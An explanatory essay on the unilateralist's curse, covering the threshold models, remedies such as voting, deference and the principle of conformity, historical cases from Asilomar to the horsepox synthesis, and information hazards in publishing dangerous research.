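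Cohen and Li's contribution is to separate this mistake from the assumption that players already know how others behave. That assumption fits experienced players best, but they are also the most likely to have noticed the mistake. Cohen and Li's version applies to people facing a situation for the first time, and it still accounts for much of what happens in the experiments.

People seem to go wrong in drawing the inference rather than in judging other people. Cohen and Li describe a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues in which people bid against computer players that copied the bidders' own past behaviour. The results count against the idea that bidders simply have false beliefs about how their opponents play. Other recent experiments trace much of the winner's curse to difficulty with *contingent thinking*, working out what would follow if some event happened. If so, it might help to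 ask a would-be unilateralist directly: "Suppose that everyone else has already considered this and decided against it. Why did they?"

### Does the curse affect only irrational people?

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the central result holds only for naive actors. This is right in theory, and Bostrom and colleagues largely agree. They accept that sufficiently rational actors can manage the curse without communicating, but they doubt that people are rational enough, because the calculation is hard and the value of a real action is seldom given as a single number.

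They also point out that real people start from different assumptions, or *priors*, whereas the threshold calculation uses the same prior for everyone. The essay replies that the argument can hold without equal priors, especially if people's evidence is accurate. Suppose one of the five scientists starts 90% confident that papers of this kind do good. If the other four follow their signals and stay silent, that scientist should lower the estimate for this paper to 25%.

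I think different priors do more damage by making other people's silence harder to interpret. If four colleagues would have opposed the paper whatever they found, because they distrust the whole line of research, then their silence is no evidence against this paper in particular, and the optimist can go back to trusting their own signal. Sometimes the colleagues really are like this. But it is also a very convenient belief about people who disagree with you, and the optimist can't easily check it without talking to them.

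Actors also need to know roughly how many others there are. Suppose each of the 15 scientists believes that only five people have the result. Each one with a favourable signal will then write about 43% of the time, when the right figure is about 15%, and a harmful paper will appear 82% of the time. People who have made a secret discovery will find it hard to estimate how many others have made it too.

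A rough correction is much better than none. In the bell-curve model, if twenty actors all used the threshold meant for four, an action worth −1 would go ahead 37% of the time, compared with 97% with no correction. Not everyone needs to do the mathematics, because a habit of requiring 75% or 80% confidence before acting alone would have much the same effect.

The harder problem is getting everyone to adjust their judgment. The people who don't adjust are the most likely to act, and others can't make up for them by being more careful. If five of the 15 scientists don't adjust, a harmful paper will appear 76% of the time even if the other ten never publish.

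## What do consultation, voting and deference achieve, and what do they cost?

People who consult each other or agree on who will decide can usually reduce the unilateralist's curse more than people who adjust their judgment in private. If five actors vote on an action worth −1, a majority approves it only about 3% of the time, whereas at least one of five naive actors would go ahead 58% of the time. But group decisions take time, and consulting people about a dangerous secret usually means telling them the secret. The result also depends on who gets a vote and whether a single objection can block the action.

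### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people should become less likely to act alone, or to block something alone, by just enough to remove the group's bias. A group that followed it would still make mistakes, but it would not generally tend to do too much or too little.

People can follow the principle by raising their own threshold for acting. Bostrom and colleagues also describe several methods that rely on other people's judgment.

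The most direct remedy for the unilateralist's curse is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning, then act on the group's best joint estimate of the action's value. In the naive model, where everyone's evidence is equally good, that estimate is the simple average. Discussion can also reveal that someone has missed an important fact. But people often still disagree after hearing all the same arguments, so the group may need another way to decide.

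The group could decide by majority vote. Everyone able to take the action votes, accepts the result and encourages the others to accept it too. Votes don't measure how strongly people feel, so a wildly optimistic estimate counts no more than a mildly favourable one.

If the actors can't communicate, each can imagine a vote and act only if they think a majority would approve. The scientist who revealed the airborne HIV variant knew that most of his colleagues thought publication was too risky, so an imagined vote would have kept him quiet. Imagined votes are much less useful to someone who doesn't know what the others think. If actions are as likely to be good as bad, a person whose only evidence is their own positive estimate should expect most other people's estimates to be positive too. They will then win every vote they imagine, so five such people face the same 58% risk as they would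 without the vote. Bostrom and colleagues expect imagined votes to help even when the predictions are inaccurate, but only if the optimists realise they are optimistic.

People can also defer to existing laws or customs, provided that the bias would disappear if everyone did so. Many laws already require a democratic decision or assign it to a particular authority, and people are used to obeying them. This works less well across borders. Suppose five countries could each spray sulphates into the atmosphere, spraying is worth −1, and each country follows a majority vote of its own five experts. Each vote wrongly favours spraying only 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one country sprays is about 15%.

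Finally, a group can hand the decision to an arbitrary member. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the tallest person able to act decides, and everyone else holds back. This removes the curse because height has nothing to do with optimism. Letting a volunteer decide would bring it back, since the most enthusiastic person is likely to volunteer. However, nothing corrects the tallest person's mistakes, and people are unlikely to accept such a rule.

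#### "Comply in action, defy in thought"

Voting, obeying the law and letting the tallest person decide are all forms of *deference*. People who defer give up the decision but keep their opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". A scientist who loses a vote on whether to publish can still believe that publication would save lives, and can argue for another vote, but doesn't publish.

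In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare their case for complying with a decision one thinks is wrong to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. Raz argued that people normally have reason to accept an authority if they would do what they ought to do more reliably by following it than by relying on their own judgment. In the naive model, where an action is worth either +1 or −1, one person correctly judges whether it is good or bad 84% of the time, and a majority of five does so 97% of the time. Someone who always follows the vote will sometimes have to give up a good idea, but will be right more often overall.

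### How well do the remedies work?

The table compares ways for five actors to decide. The first and last columns of figures assume that the actors' errors are independent and unbiased. The middle column adds a shared tendency to overrate the action by half a standard deviation.

| How the five decide | Action worth −1 goes ahead | Action worth −1 goes ahead, with shared optimism | Action worth +1 doesn't happen |
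| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone can act alone | 58% | 84% | less than 1% |
| Anyone can act alone, using the raised threshold | 8% | 23% | 5% |
| The tallest decides | 16% | 31% | 16% |
| Any two must agree | 18% | 49% | less than 1% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 17% | 3% |
| Pooled estimate | 1% | 13% | 1% |
| All five must agree | less than 1% | less than 1% | 58% |

Bostrom and colleagues compare most of these strategies by their expected payoff. They regard fully shared information as ideal where people can achieve it. A majority vote comes close to the payoff of actors who know the action's true value. The raised threshold and the tallest-decides rule do somewhat worse, but still come fairly close without any communication. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a group might combine several methods, depending on its existing rules and how easily its members can talk, and they don't claim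 that one method is best everywhere.

If half of all proposals are worth +1 and half are worth −1, perfect judgment would gain an average of 0.50 per proposal. Pooling gains 0.49, voting 0.47, raising the threshold for action 0.43, and letting the tallest person decide 0.34. Five naive actors gain only 0.21.

Voting protects a group much less against optimism that everyone shares, because it can cancel only errors that differ from person to person. With shared optimism, a majority approves the harmful action about 17% of the time, more than five times as often as without it.

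Requiring one other person to agree would cut the risk from 58% to 18%, and the group would still carry out almost every good action. So a would-be unilateralist who can't organise a vote could gain a lot by finding one colleague who independently thinks the action is a good idea. A colleague who has heard only the case for acting provides a much weaker check.

### The pause in recombinant DNA research

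In the 1970s, biologists agreed to stop certain genetic engineering experiments until they could assess the risks together. This began in 1971, when Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to join bacterial genes to those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, because he was worried about putting such genes into a virus that grows in bacteria found in the human gut. Berg then asked other scientists for their opinions.

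Within a few years, new methods let researchers copy DNA from almost any organism, and the worry spread. Berg met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974, and that July *Science* published the group's open letter calling for a voluntary moratorium until an international conference could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

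The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, puts the attendance at about 150 people, mostly American scientists, along with 16 journalists and representatives of companies and government agencies. They concluded, over the objections of some prominent participants, that the research should resume under strict guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies in other countries later issued.

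Any laboratory with the right skills could have carried on during the pause. Bostrom and colleagues use the pause to show that people can create a new way of deciding together when no existing institution is suitable. The scientists had a narrow question, and they agreed to the pause knowing that a conference would review it.

Whether the pause prevented any harm is less clear. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) reports that scientists have since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health, and that those who saw no risk were right. The pause may still have been sensible, since there was very little data at the time and it lasted only months. But Asilomar is better evidence that competing scientists can hold back together than that doing so prevents disasters.

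Fredrickson describes about five more years of angry public dispute after the agreement, during which politicians drafted bills to control the research and opponents went to court to stop it. Critics complained that scientists had taken the lead on a question that concerned everyone, and that the conference had ignored biological warfare and the ethics of altering human genes. Berg replies that those possibilities were still remote, and that a three-day meeting had to concentrate on the immediate risks. He thinks scientists gained the public's trust because they raised the alarm about their own work and let journalists watch them argue.

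Berg doubts that the same approach would work for more recent controversies, such as research on embryonic stem cells. The people at Asilomar disagreed about the danger, but they all wanted the science to continue and didn't want others to write the rules. He expects a similar conference to end in deadlock when people have money at stake or hold opposing moral views. This fits the theory, since consultation can correct mistaken estimates of a common goal but can't create one.

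### When consulting people spreads the secret

Asking colleagues whether to reveal a dangerous discovery can mean revealing it to them. If the five HIV scientists consult five more, ten people will be able to publish. If all ten are naive, the risk rises from 58% to 82%. If they all agree to publish only when at least six vote in favour, it falls to about 0.2%. So wider consultation can greatly reduce or greatly increase the risk, depending on whether the people consulted will accept the result of the vote.

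The scientists could reduce this risk by consulting people who already know the secret, but those people may share the scientists' blind spots. The scientists could also describe the problem to outsiders without the details that make it dangerous, though the outsiders may then be unable to judge the danger.

The working paper suggests a way for the scientists to consider outsiders' views without telling them anything. The scientists imagine that everyone else knows how to make the virus spread through the air, then ask themselves whether a majority would want the details released in the real world, where few people have them. They ask about the real world because releasing details that everyone already knew would do no further harm. But the scientists still have to predict the vote themselves, and the most optimistic of them may predict the answer they want.

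### Delay and biased institutions

Organising a vote also takes time, especially if the people involved don't know who the others are. If half of all proposals are again worth +1 and half are worth −1, the good ones would have to lose about 53% of their value while waiting for a vote before five naive actors did better. Delay is therefore a strong objection in an emergency, but usually a weak one when the action would be almost as useful next month. A deadline also helps, because without one opponents can block an action indefinitely by always asking for more discussion.

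Deferring to existing institutions is quicker, but they may be biased or out of date. Armstrong gives the example of experiments that altered flu viruses and carried a small risk of a catastrophic leak. When critics challenged the work, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Such checks may be enough for ordinary research, but approval adds little if the reviewers all share the researchers' optimism. Sometimes no effective institution exists. Governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to regulate pollution, so the designer of leaded petrol could have obeyed every rule and still caused enormous harm.

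Bostrom and colleagues accept that deference can mean following a biased procedure. People could respond by deferring only to institutions they trust, but an optimist may easily lose trust in any committee that rejects an idea. It is safer to decide whether a committee deserves deference before it rules on one's proposal.

The working paper also warns that conformity can strengthen groups that are already powerful. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy the cartel by leaving. The bosses may even believe that they serve the common good. If they adopted the principle of conformity, each would be slower to leave, and everyone else would be worse off.

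### Who should get a vote?

The simplest rule is to give a vote only to those who could take the action. Bostrom and colleagues point out that these people are often fairly easy to identify. But, as in the mosquito-button example, this rule excludes anyone who rejected the idea too early to have acquired the means. If only those who went ahead can vote, the voters will be optimists judging their own project.

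One alternative is to include everyone competent to judge, whether or not they could act. This would bring back the people who turned the idea down, but someone has to decide who counts as competent. Adding people with poor information can also make a vote less accurate. If three experts are each right 84% of the time, their majority is right 93% of the time. If two people who are no better than a coin toss join them, the majority is right only 86% of the time.

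The people an action would affect may have a stronger moral claim to a say in it than the people able to take it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a case in which two of the three people able to act are in favour, but almost all of the millions of others who would live with the consequences are against. A vote among the three would approve the action. It seems wrong to ignore the millions, even if the three know more about the subject. Expertise and legitimacy are different reasons for giving someone a vote. Because the curse is a problem of mistaken estimates, it gives a reason to seek more good judgments but doesn't settle how much say people should have over risks that others impose on them.

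There is also a case for excluding from a vote someone who could act. Suppose four countries agree to accept a vote on sulphate spraying, and a fifth wants to vote but will ignore the result. Letting it influence the others while it gives up nothing seems unfair, and excluding it might encourage it to cooperate. In the naive model, though, exclusion alone would not reduce the risk. If the fifth country sprays whenever its own estimate is positive, and the others spray only with at least three votes in favour, the risk is about 17% whether or not the fifth country votes.

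Real negotiations may not give everyone an equal say. Armstrong describes how talks on international problems such as pollution continue until all the powerful parties accept the result, at least grudgingly, and the weaker objectors are few enough to overrule. This may stop a single country from acting alone, but it is quite different from taking the majority view of everyone affected.

### When anyone can say no

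Groups sometimes try to prevent unilateral action by giving every member a veto. This creates the spoiler case, which some effective altruists call the *bureaucrat's curse*. If any of five people can block an action worth +1, at least one will wrongly block it about 58% of the time.

People can create a veto without meaning to. Someone who asks ten colleagues about a plan and hears one strong objection may feel it would be irresponsible to continue. But if the plan is worth +1, at least one of the ten will think it harmful 82% of the time. An optimist who treats every objection as decisive therefore lets the most pessimistic adviser decide, and asking more people makes a veto of a good plan more likely. It would be better to find out what the typical adviser thinks, while checking whether the objector knows something the others don't.

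Similar problems arise when people review each other's writing for dangerous information. *Heckler's veto* usually refers to stopping a speech by shouting it down or taking offence, but people also use it for a reviewer's power to block publication alone. A reviewer who blocks a post that the four other reviewers think is fine is acting unilaterally, just like an author who publishes against everyone's advice. If the reviewers voted instead, the chance of blocking a post worth +1 would fall from 58% to 3%.

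A vote won't help if only one reviewer has the expertise to see the danger. That reviewer would have to explain the problem, which might spread the dangerous information, or ask the others to take the objection on trust. The others may be unable to tell an expert with good reason to withhold the details from someone who is merely being obstructive.

Online forums can hold the vote after publication by letting readers downvote posts. This can work for minor matters, because authors learn from seeing which posts readers reject. But downvotes can't make a stranger's home address secret again after someone has posted it.

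A veto may also fail to stop the action. Countries that can't get a resolution through the UN Security Council can sometimes act without one, and an author whose post the reviewers block may be able to publish it elsewhere. The reviewers still face a unilateralist situation, and may have driven away authors who were willing to consult them.

### Do consultation and conformity improve decisions?

The calculations for voting assume that people form their own opinions and report them honestly. Discussion can undermine the first assumption. Isopi, Nosenzo and Starmer (2014), in *Does consultation improve decision-making?*, showed 342 students two paintings and asked whether Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky had painted each one. Of the students, 72 worked alone and 270 first discussed the paintings online for five minutes in groups of six. Everyone then answered privately and earned £1.50 for each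 correct answer.

Students who had talked to others did worse than those who worked alone. More of them got both answers wrong (51% compared with 29%), and they earned 22% less. Yet the more the members of a group agreed, the more helpful they thought the discussion had been. On average, they rated it 6.56 out of 10 in unanimous groups and 2.40 in groups where no pair of answers had majority support.

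Groups tended to settle on the first suggestion, and suggestions were often wrong. For one of the paintings, 35% of suggestions were correct, while 64% of the students working alone got it right. Isopi and colleagues think the less informed students may have been more confident, and therefore quicker to speak.

Groups generally do better on problems where someone who knows the answer can prove it to the rest, such as a logic puzzle. These students had no way to prove who had painted what. Scientists may be in a similar position when they judge whether a discovery will do more harm than good, so an early, confident opinion could easily mislead them. They could guard against this by writing down their own estimates before the discussion starts.

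Even independent votes would not always have given the students the right answer. If five of those working alone had voted on the painting that 64% got right, the majority would have been correct about 75% of the time. But only 44% were right about the other painting, and a majority of five would have been correct 39% of the time. Under Condorcet's theorem, majority voting improves accuracy only when the voters are more likely to be right than wrong.

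Pressure to agree can also stop a group from noticing that its opinion is out of date. In another laboratory experiment, 240 university students made 100 choices between two buttons, one of which gave a higher reward on average. After 60 rounds, the other button became the better one without warning. The study compared 30 people working alone, 30 who could also see a record of past results, and two sets of 30 three-person groups that decided by majority vote. In one set, members gained an extra point for voting with the majority and lost two for voting against it.

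Before the change, the groups with these rewards and penalties chose the better button 79% of the time, which was the highest score but not significantly better than the other groups' scores. After the change, they had the lowest score, 37%, and took about 30 rounds to catch up. Just after the change, a student who disagreed with the majority was right more than 60% of the time, so the penalty discouraged people from voting for the better button when the group most needed those votes.

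The students played many rounds and saw the results each time, whereas a group deciding whether to release a dangerous discovery may get only one chance. Still, the experiment supports the "defy in thought" part of "comply in action, defy in thought", because all the groups followed the majority's decision, but those that penalised dissent adapted more slowly.

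## Has acting alone done more harm than good in the past?

Nobody has added up the gains and losses from people acting alone, and many of the best-known examples don't involve the unilateralist's curse. But the successes among them support a serious objection to the principle of conformity: a great deal of progress might not have happened if people in the past had been less willing to act alone.

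Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They imagine "backtesting" the principle on history and concede that it isn't at all clear that following it would have made the world better. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks who faced hostility from their contemporaries. The 2016 article gives the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers. In their 2013 working paper, they had used Galileo instead, and called it "embarrassing for our argumentation" that the principle seemed to require him to obey the Church.

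*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further, claiming that the benefits of unilateral action far outweigh the costs in most areas. It adds Ignaz Semmelweis, Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman to the list of successes. Schindler and Tubman are poor examples because the curse concerns people who share the same aims. Schindler saved Jews from the Nazis and Tubman led people out of slavery, so their opponents didn't share their aims. The other cases need a closer look.

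### Austin's rabbits

The clearest disaster in the 2016 article happened in Australia. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, imported rabbits from England, partly for hunting, and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. Their descendants overran much of the country. Rabbits still cost Australian farming an estimated $200 million a year, according to The Mandarin's *Australia’s rabbit plague started with 24 rabbits*.

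Other people had brought rabbits to Australia before Austin did. Five rabbits arrived with the first British fleet in 1788, and settlers made at least 90 more importations over the next 70 years, as the Texas television station KVIA reported. Bostrom and colleagues write that there were virtually no wild rabbits in Australia before Austin's release, though many people could have introduced them, which makes it sound as if everyone else had held back. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, found genetic evidence that the invasion came from Austin's animals. The earlier rabbits failed to spread, probably because they lacked the wild ancestry that helped Austin's survive in the Australian countryside.

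Dozens of people had already imported rabbits before Austin brought in a more dangerous kind, so he wasn't overruling a cautious majority. If most settlers thought rabbits were harmless, they were all making the same mistake, and a vote would have approved his shipment. But the number of importations still mattered. If each of 90 importations had a 1% chance of starting an invasion, the chance that at least one would was about 60%.

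### Nuclear secrets

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, prepared an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its editors believed that secrecy kept the public out of decisions about nuclear weapons. They sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, according to the federal court ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). Officials replied that parts were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine decided to publish anyway, and the government went to court.

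Warren, the judge, found experts on both sides. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, urged the magazine to consider the damage the article might do and asked the court to give both sides a last chance to settle. Warren offered the two sides a panel of mediators made up of two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge. They didn't both agree to it, so he banned the technical passages. He cited a "disparity of risk", because someone could later correct a mistaken ban but nobody could undo a nuclear war. According to a second ruling that year by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, the magazine then argued that the key concepts were already public. It published the article in November.

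This was close to a unilateralist situation. One magazine could reveal the secret, the effect would be much the same whoever revealed it, and both sides said they opposed the spread of nuclear weapons. But the silence of those who already knew the secret was weak evidence against publishing. Five countries had the bomb by Warren's count (Bostrom and colleagues say four), and each had a military reason to keep the secret from its rivals. The Federation's advice was better evidence. It is still unclear whether publication did any harm. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, but would not enable anyone to make one in a basement.

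Bostrom and colleagues also say that Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, "unilaterally triggered" Britain's atomic bomb project. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls realising in February 1939 that a bomb was possible and trying to push the idea out of his mind. After Germany invaded Poland that September, he decided that work on a bomb was necessary to deter Hitler from using one.

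Rotblat's part was smaller than this suggests. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he asked James Chadwick, who directed his work in Liverpool, for permission before starting his research. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls were working on the same question without his knowledge, and British scientists formed a committee on it in March 1940 without telling him, so Britain would probably have started without him. His decision is also easier to understand as part of a race, since he acted out of fear of a German bomb and resigned in late 1944 when he learned that the Germans had given up on building one.

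Another episode from 1939 fits the curse better. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart describes how Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, tried to keep research on splitting uranium atoms from the Nazis. The crucial question was whether each split atom released enough neutrons to split others and start a chain reaction. By mid-March, a group at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had both found that splitting uranium released some neutrons. Joliot's team published this, but nobody had yet published how many. Enrico Fermi, the leading physicist at Columbia, disliked secrecy but agreed to go along with the majority of his colleagues, and the group delayed its papers. Leading British physicists offered their support, and a laboratory in Washington promised to hold back future results.

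Joliot's team refused to join the pact because its members objected to secrecy on principle and thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and worried about losing credit and research funding if someone else published first. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom (the true figure is about 2.5). Many physicists now took chain reactions seriously, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research programmes.

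One team was enough to defeat the pact, even though another team with similar results had agreed to wait. Both groups feared Hitler, so they disagreed mainly about what publication would do, although the French were also thinking about their rivals. The episode counts against the claim in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that people understand the dangers of sharing weapons technology so well that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor.

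Physicists did better in 1940, when a group at Columbia withheld its finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. German scientists measured the absorption wrongly and abandoned carbon. Weart thinks publishing the correct figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. By the summer of 1940, American journals were sending papers on nuclear fission to a committee of physicists, who decided which were safe to print.

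### Galileo, Semmelweis and Petrov

Galileo promoted the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun, against the Church's orders. It is unclear how many others could have done the same. The Church was defending its own authority, and the dispute was mainly about who had the right to decide what people could teach, rather than an honest disagreement about how to serve a shared aim.

That doesn't entirely answer the objection, though. One way to follow the principle of conformity is to defer to existing institutions, and an astronomer who took that advice in the 1630s would have deferred to the Church. Someone who adopts the principle may also apply it too widely, without checking whether the case is a unilateralist situation.

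In 1847 Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, made the staff of his maternity clinic disinfect their hands, and far fewer women died after giving birth. Many doctors rejected his explanation, though they wanted to save patients too. He could only change practice in his own clinic, so doctors who disagreed could carry on as before, and the death rate soon gave him evidence that he was right. Those doctors had learned much the same mistaken theories of disease, so their agreement with each other was weak evidence against him.

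Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre in September 1983 when its computers reported incoming American missiles. He judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Nobody else held his post that night, so he had no reason to think he was the most optimistic of many people facing the same choice. He also helped to prevent an action. When any one of several officers can stop a nuclear launch, they are in a spoiler case, with a bias towards doing nothing, which is good when a mistaken launch could kill millions of people.

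The table applies the five questions to each case. In a clear unilateralist situation, the first four answers are yes and the last is no.

| Case | Could one actor suffice? | Could others have acted? | Were errors independent? | Was the aim shared? | Did the value depend on who acted? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austin's rabbits | Yes | Yes, and many did | Probably not | Partly | Yes, because the rabbits differed |
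| Joliot's results | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Hydrogen bomb article | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Rotblat | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Galileo | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | Possibly |
| Semmelweis | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Petrov | Yes | No | Doesn't apply | Yes | No |

Only the two decisions to publish nuclear research come close to being examples of the unilateralist's curse. The most admired dissenters are therefore weak evidence against the principle of conformity, and Austin's release of rabbits is weak evidence for it.

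### Are the successes just easier to remember?

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that acting alone may look better than it was because people remember the successes, which may have been rarer than the failures but more extreme. If so, selective memory is a poor defence of the principle, because a few large successes can outweigh many small failures. If nine unilateral actions each do harm worth 1 and a tenth does good worth 20, the world gains 11 overall. The defence works only if people have forgotten enough harm to outweigh the famous successes.

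People can also forget the harm that conformity does. If a scientist gave in to hostile colleagues and abandoned a good idea, historians may never hear of it.

Another reply is that the curse may have helped by offsetting other pressures. Scholars in earlier centuries were arguably far too deferential to authority. If so, a tendency to act alone too often would have brought them closer to the right amount of dissent, and the principle of conformity would have made matters worse. In the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare correcting only one of the two biases to putting a new boot on one foot and keeping an old moccasin on the other.

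In the bell-curve model, the best action threshold for five actors is about 1.13. If fear of punishment already makes each of them that cautious, they miss an action worth +1 only about 5% of the time. If they then learn about the curse and add the same correction again, they miss it about 58% of the time. So before correcting for the curse, people need to know how much pressure already holds them back.

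Bostrom and colleagues think this pressure has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for being original and first. The LessWrong essay replies that plenty of it remains, from loyalty to friends, lawsuits, and lost funding or promotions. Both can be right, because a young researcher who wants to publish a striking result faces very different pressures from one who wants to accuse an employer of wrongdoing.

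The 2013 working paper also suggests that people may simply have been lucky. Luck seems an unlikely explanation for centuries of success, but less so if all the gambles depended on whether science and innovation would turn out well, because humanity would then have needed to be lucky only once. It is hard to see what evidence could rule this out.

Even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far, that could change as the possible harm grows. A reader of the LessWrong essay argues that if one person hadn't invented the machine gun, someone else would have slightly later, but that some future inventions could decide humanity's fate. Another points out that people in every age could have said something similar. It is more useful to ask whether anyone could correct a particular mistake in time.

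### When institutions absorb the mistakes

Armstrong argued in 2016 that society often works well even when individuals judge badly. Courts, politics, markets and academia set people against each other and make use of their biases. A defence lawyer can argue a weak case with complete conviction because the prosecutor will attack it and someone else will decide. Institutions also adapt to keep past problems from happening again. Armstrong's point doesn't depend on the philosopher Edmund Burke's stronger view that there is a collective wisdom in tradition.

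This is why Armstrong's malaria researcher can submit a risky molecule for trials and rely on them to catch any danger. Suppose any of five researchers could submit a molecule worth −1, and the trials stop 19 out of 20 harmful drugs. The chance that the molecule reaches patients falls from 58% to about 3%, roughly what a majority vote would achieve. But this protection depends on how good the trials are, and it fails if the people running them assume that the researcher has already ruled out the danger.

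Leaded petrol faced no effective checks in the 1920s, so Armstrong concludes that its designer should have taken much more care. It is a weaker example of the curse, because the manufacturers profited while the public bore the harm. It also shows how slowly institutions can learn. Governments banned leaded petrol only after decades of damage, and they might not get a second chance after a catastrophe.

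Armstrong concludes that the curse matters most in three areas:

- **Tail risks.** Extreme disasters are so rare that people forget them and fail to prepare.
- **Weakly regulated areas.** If a regulator is corrupt, badly run or under the influence of the industry it oversees, companies have to take more responsibility for their own mistakes.
- **New technologies.** Governments seldom regulate a technology well before it arrives. They can often restrict a small company's product afterwards, but may struggle to do so once a company like Google has made a harmful product popular. Armstrong doesn't say that large companies should never release such products, only that they shouldn't rely on their own first estimate.

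He thought future AI would combine all three. That is still largely true in 2026, although AI is no longer unregulated. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. But unlike drug companies, these developers don't need a regulator's approval before releasing a product. They also do much of the assessment themselves, so a company that is too optimistic about its model may underestimate the risks when assessing it.

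The argument for extra caution is weaker when someone else has to approve the next step. A team that builds an AI system to diagnose cancer is in much the same position as the malaria researcher if it must convince a hospital to test the system before doctors rely on it. A company that can release a powerful model without anyone else's approval doesn't have this protection against its own mistakes.

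## Should researchers withhold a dangerous result that others could publish?

Researchers should sometimes withhold a dangerous result even if others could publish it, but they can often hold back only the most dangerous part, or wait only until defences are ready. Publication fits the model of the unilateralist's curse better than the other AI decisions that may be subject to it. One paper is enough to make a result public, the effects hardly depend on who wrote the paper, and nobody can take the result back once people have read it.

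A result like this creates an *information hazard*, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that the scientists who produce such information may not be the people who would misuse it. The scientists also have strong reasons to publish. Funders increasingly want results in the public domain, and universities seldom grant tenure for withheld papers. In the naive model, these incentives create a shared bias towards acting, which adds to the curse.

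### What rediscovery changes

Withholding a scientific result mostly delays its publication, because someone else usually finds it sooner or later. In the naive model, by contrast, a harmful action never happens if everyone holds back. Suppose ten other groups have a result, and each independently has a 5% chance of publishing it in any given year. The result has a 40% chance of coming out within a year, and only a 21% chance of staying secret for three years.

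Early rediscovery by others would reduce the harm of publishing a dangerous result, but it can't make a harmful publication good, so it doesn't by itself support the common conclusion that researchers may as well publish. Suppose publishing does 4 units of net harm for each year it brings the result forward. Publishing now then does 20 units of harm if the result would otherwise come out in five years, but only 2 if it would come out in six months. The difference matters because withholding also has drawbacks. If keeping the secret wastes effort equivalent to 3 units of harm, withholding is worthwhile for five years of protection but not for six months.

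Researchers can also make the prediction that "someone else will publish it" come true. If all ten groups believe it and publish for that reason, the result comes out at once. But a group that finds something dangerous won't necessarily publish. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got a surprising and potentially hazardous result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. Anyone who later made the same discovery couldn't know that others had decided against publishing it.

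It also matters who would make the rediscovery. Lewis and colleagues argue that publishing an easily discovered result gives attackers little help when the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, because they probably have it already or soon will. But if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, many of them might never find the result on their own. So a researcher who expects another good laboratory to find something within a year can't assume that a would-be terrorist will find it too.

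### Mousepox and the journals

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published their finding that the mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice when it carried an added gene that affects the immune system. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so a similar change might help smallpox get past the human vaccine.

According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government favoured publication largely because another group might otherwise make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. Critics thought the information could only endanger people. Another group at the same institution thought the outcome was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the experiment. Some experts thought the paper had helped defenders by showing that a vaccine alone wouldn't be enough, which prompted work on drugs against smallpox. These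 people seem to have shared an aim but disagreed about whether warning careless scientists was worth the risk of informing malicious ones.

After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help with bioweapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information especially open to misuse, and to seek outside advice on publishing them. The agreement had no legal force, but it meant that an author's own optimism was no longer enough to get a paper into those journals. Bostrom and colleagues think it may have helped to lift the curse.

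A dangerous paper that one journal rejects can still be submitted to others, however, and Inglesby (2018) observes in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that only one has to accept it. Journals that decide independently are therefore in a unilateralist situation themselves. Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants the main review to take place before an experiment starts or receives funding, because many people have already read a paper by the time it reaches a journal.

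### Horsepox

Inglesby was responding to a January 2018 paper by David Evans of the University of Alberta and his colleagues, who had built the horsepox virus from manufactured pieces of DNA. Horsepox is harmless to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a worldwide campaign eradicated it. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold smallpox. Anyone who could build smallpox from scratch could bypass the controls on those stocks.

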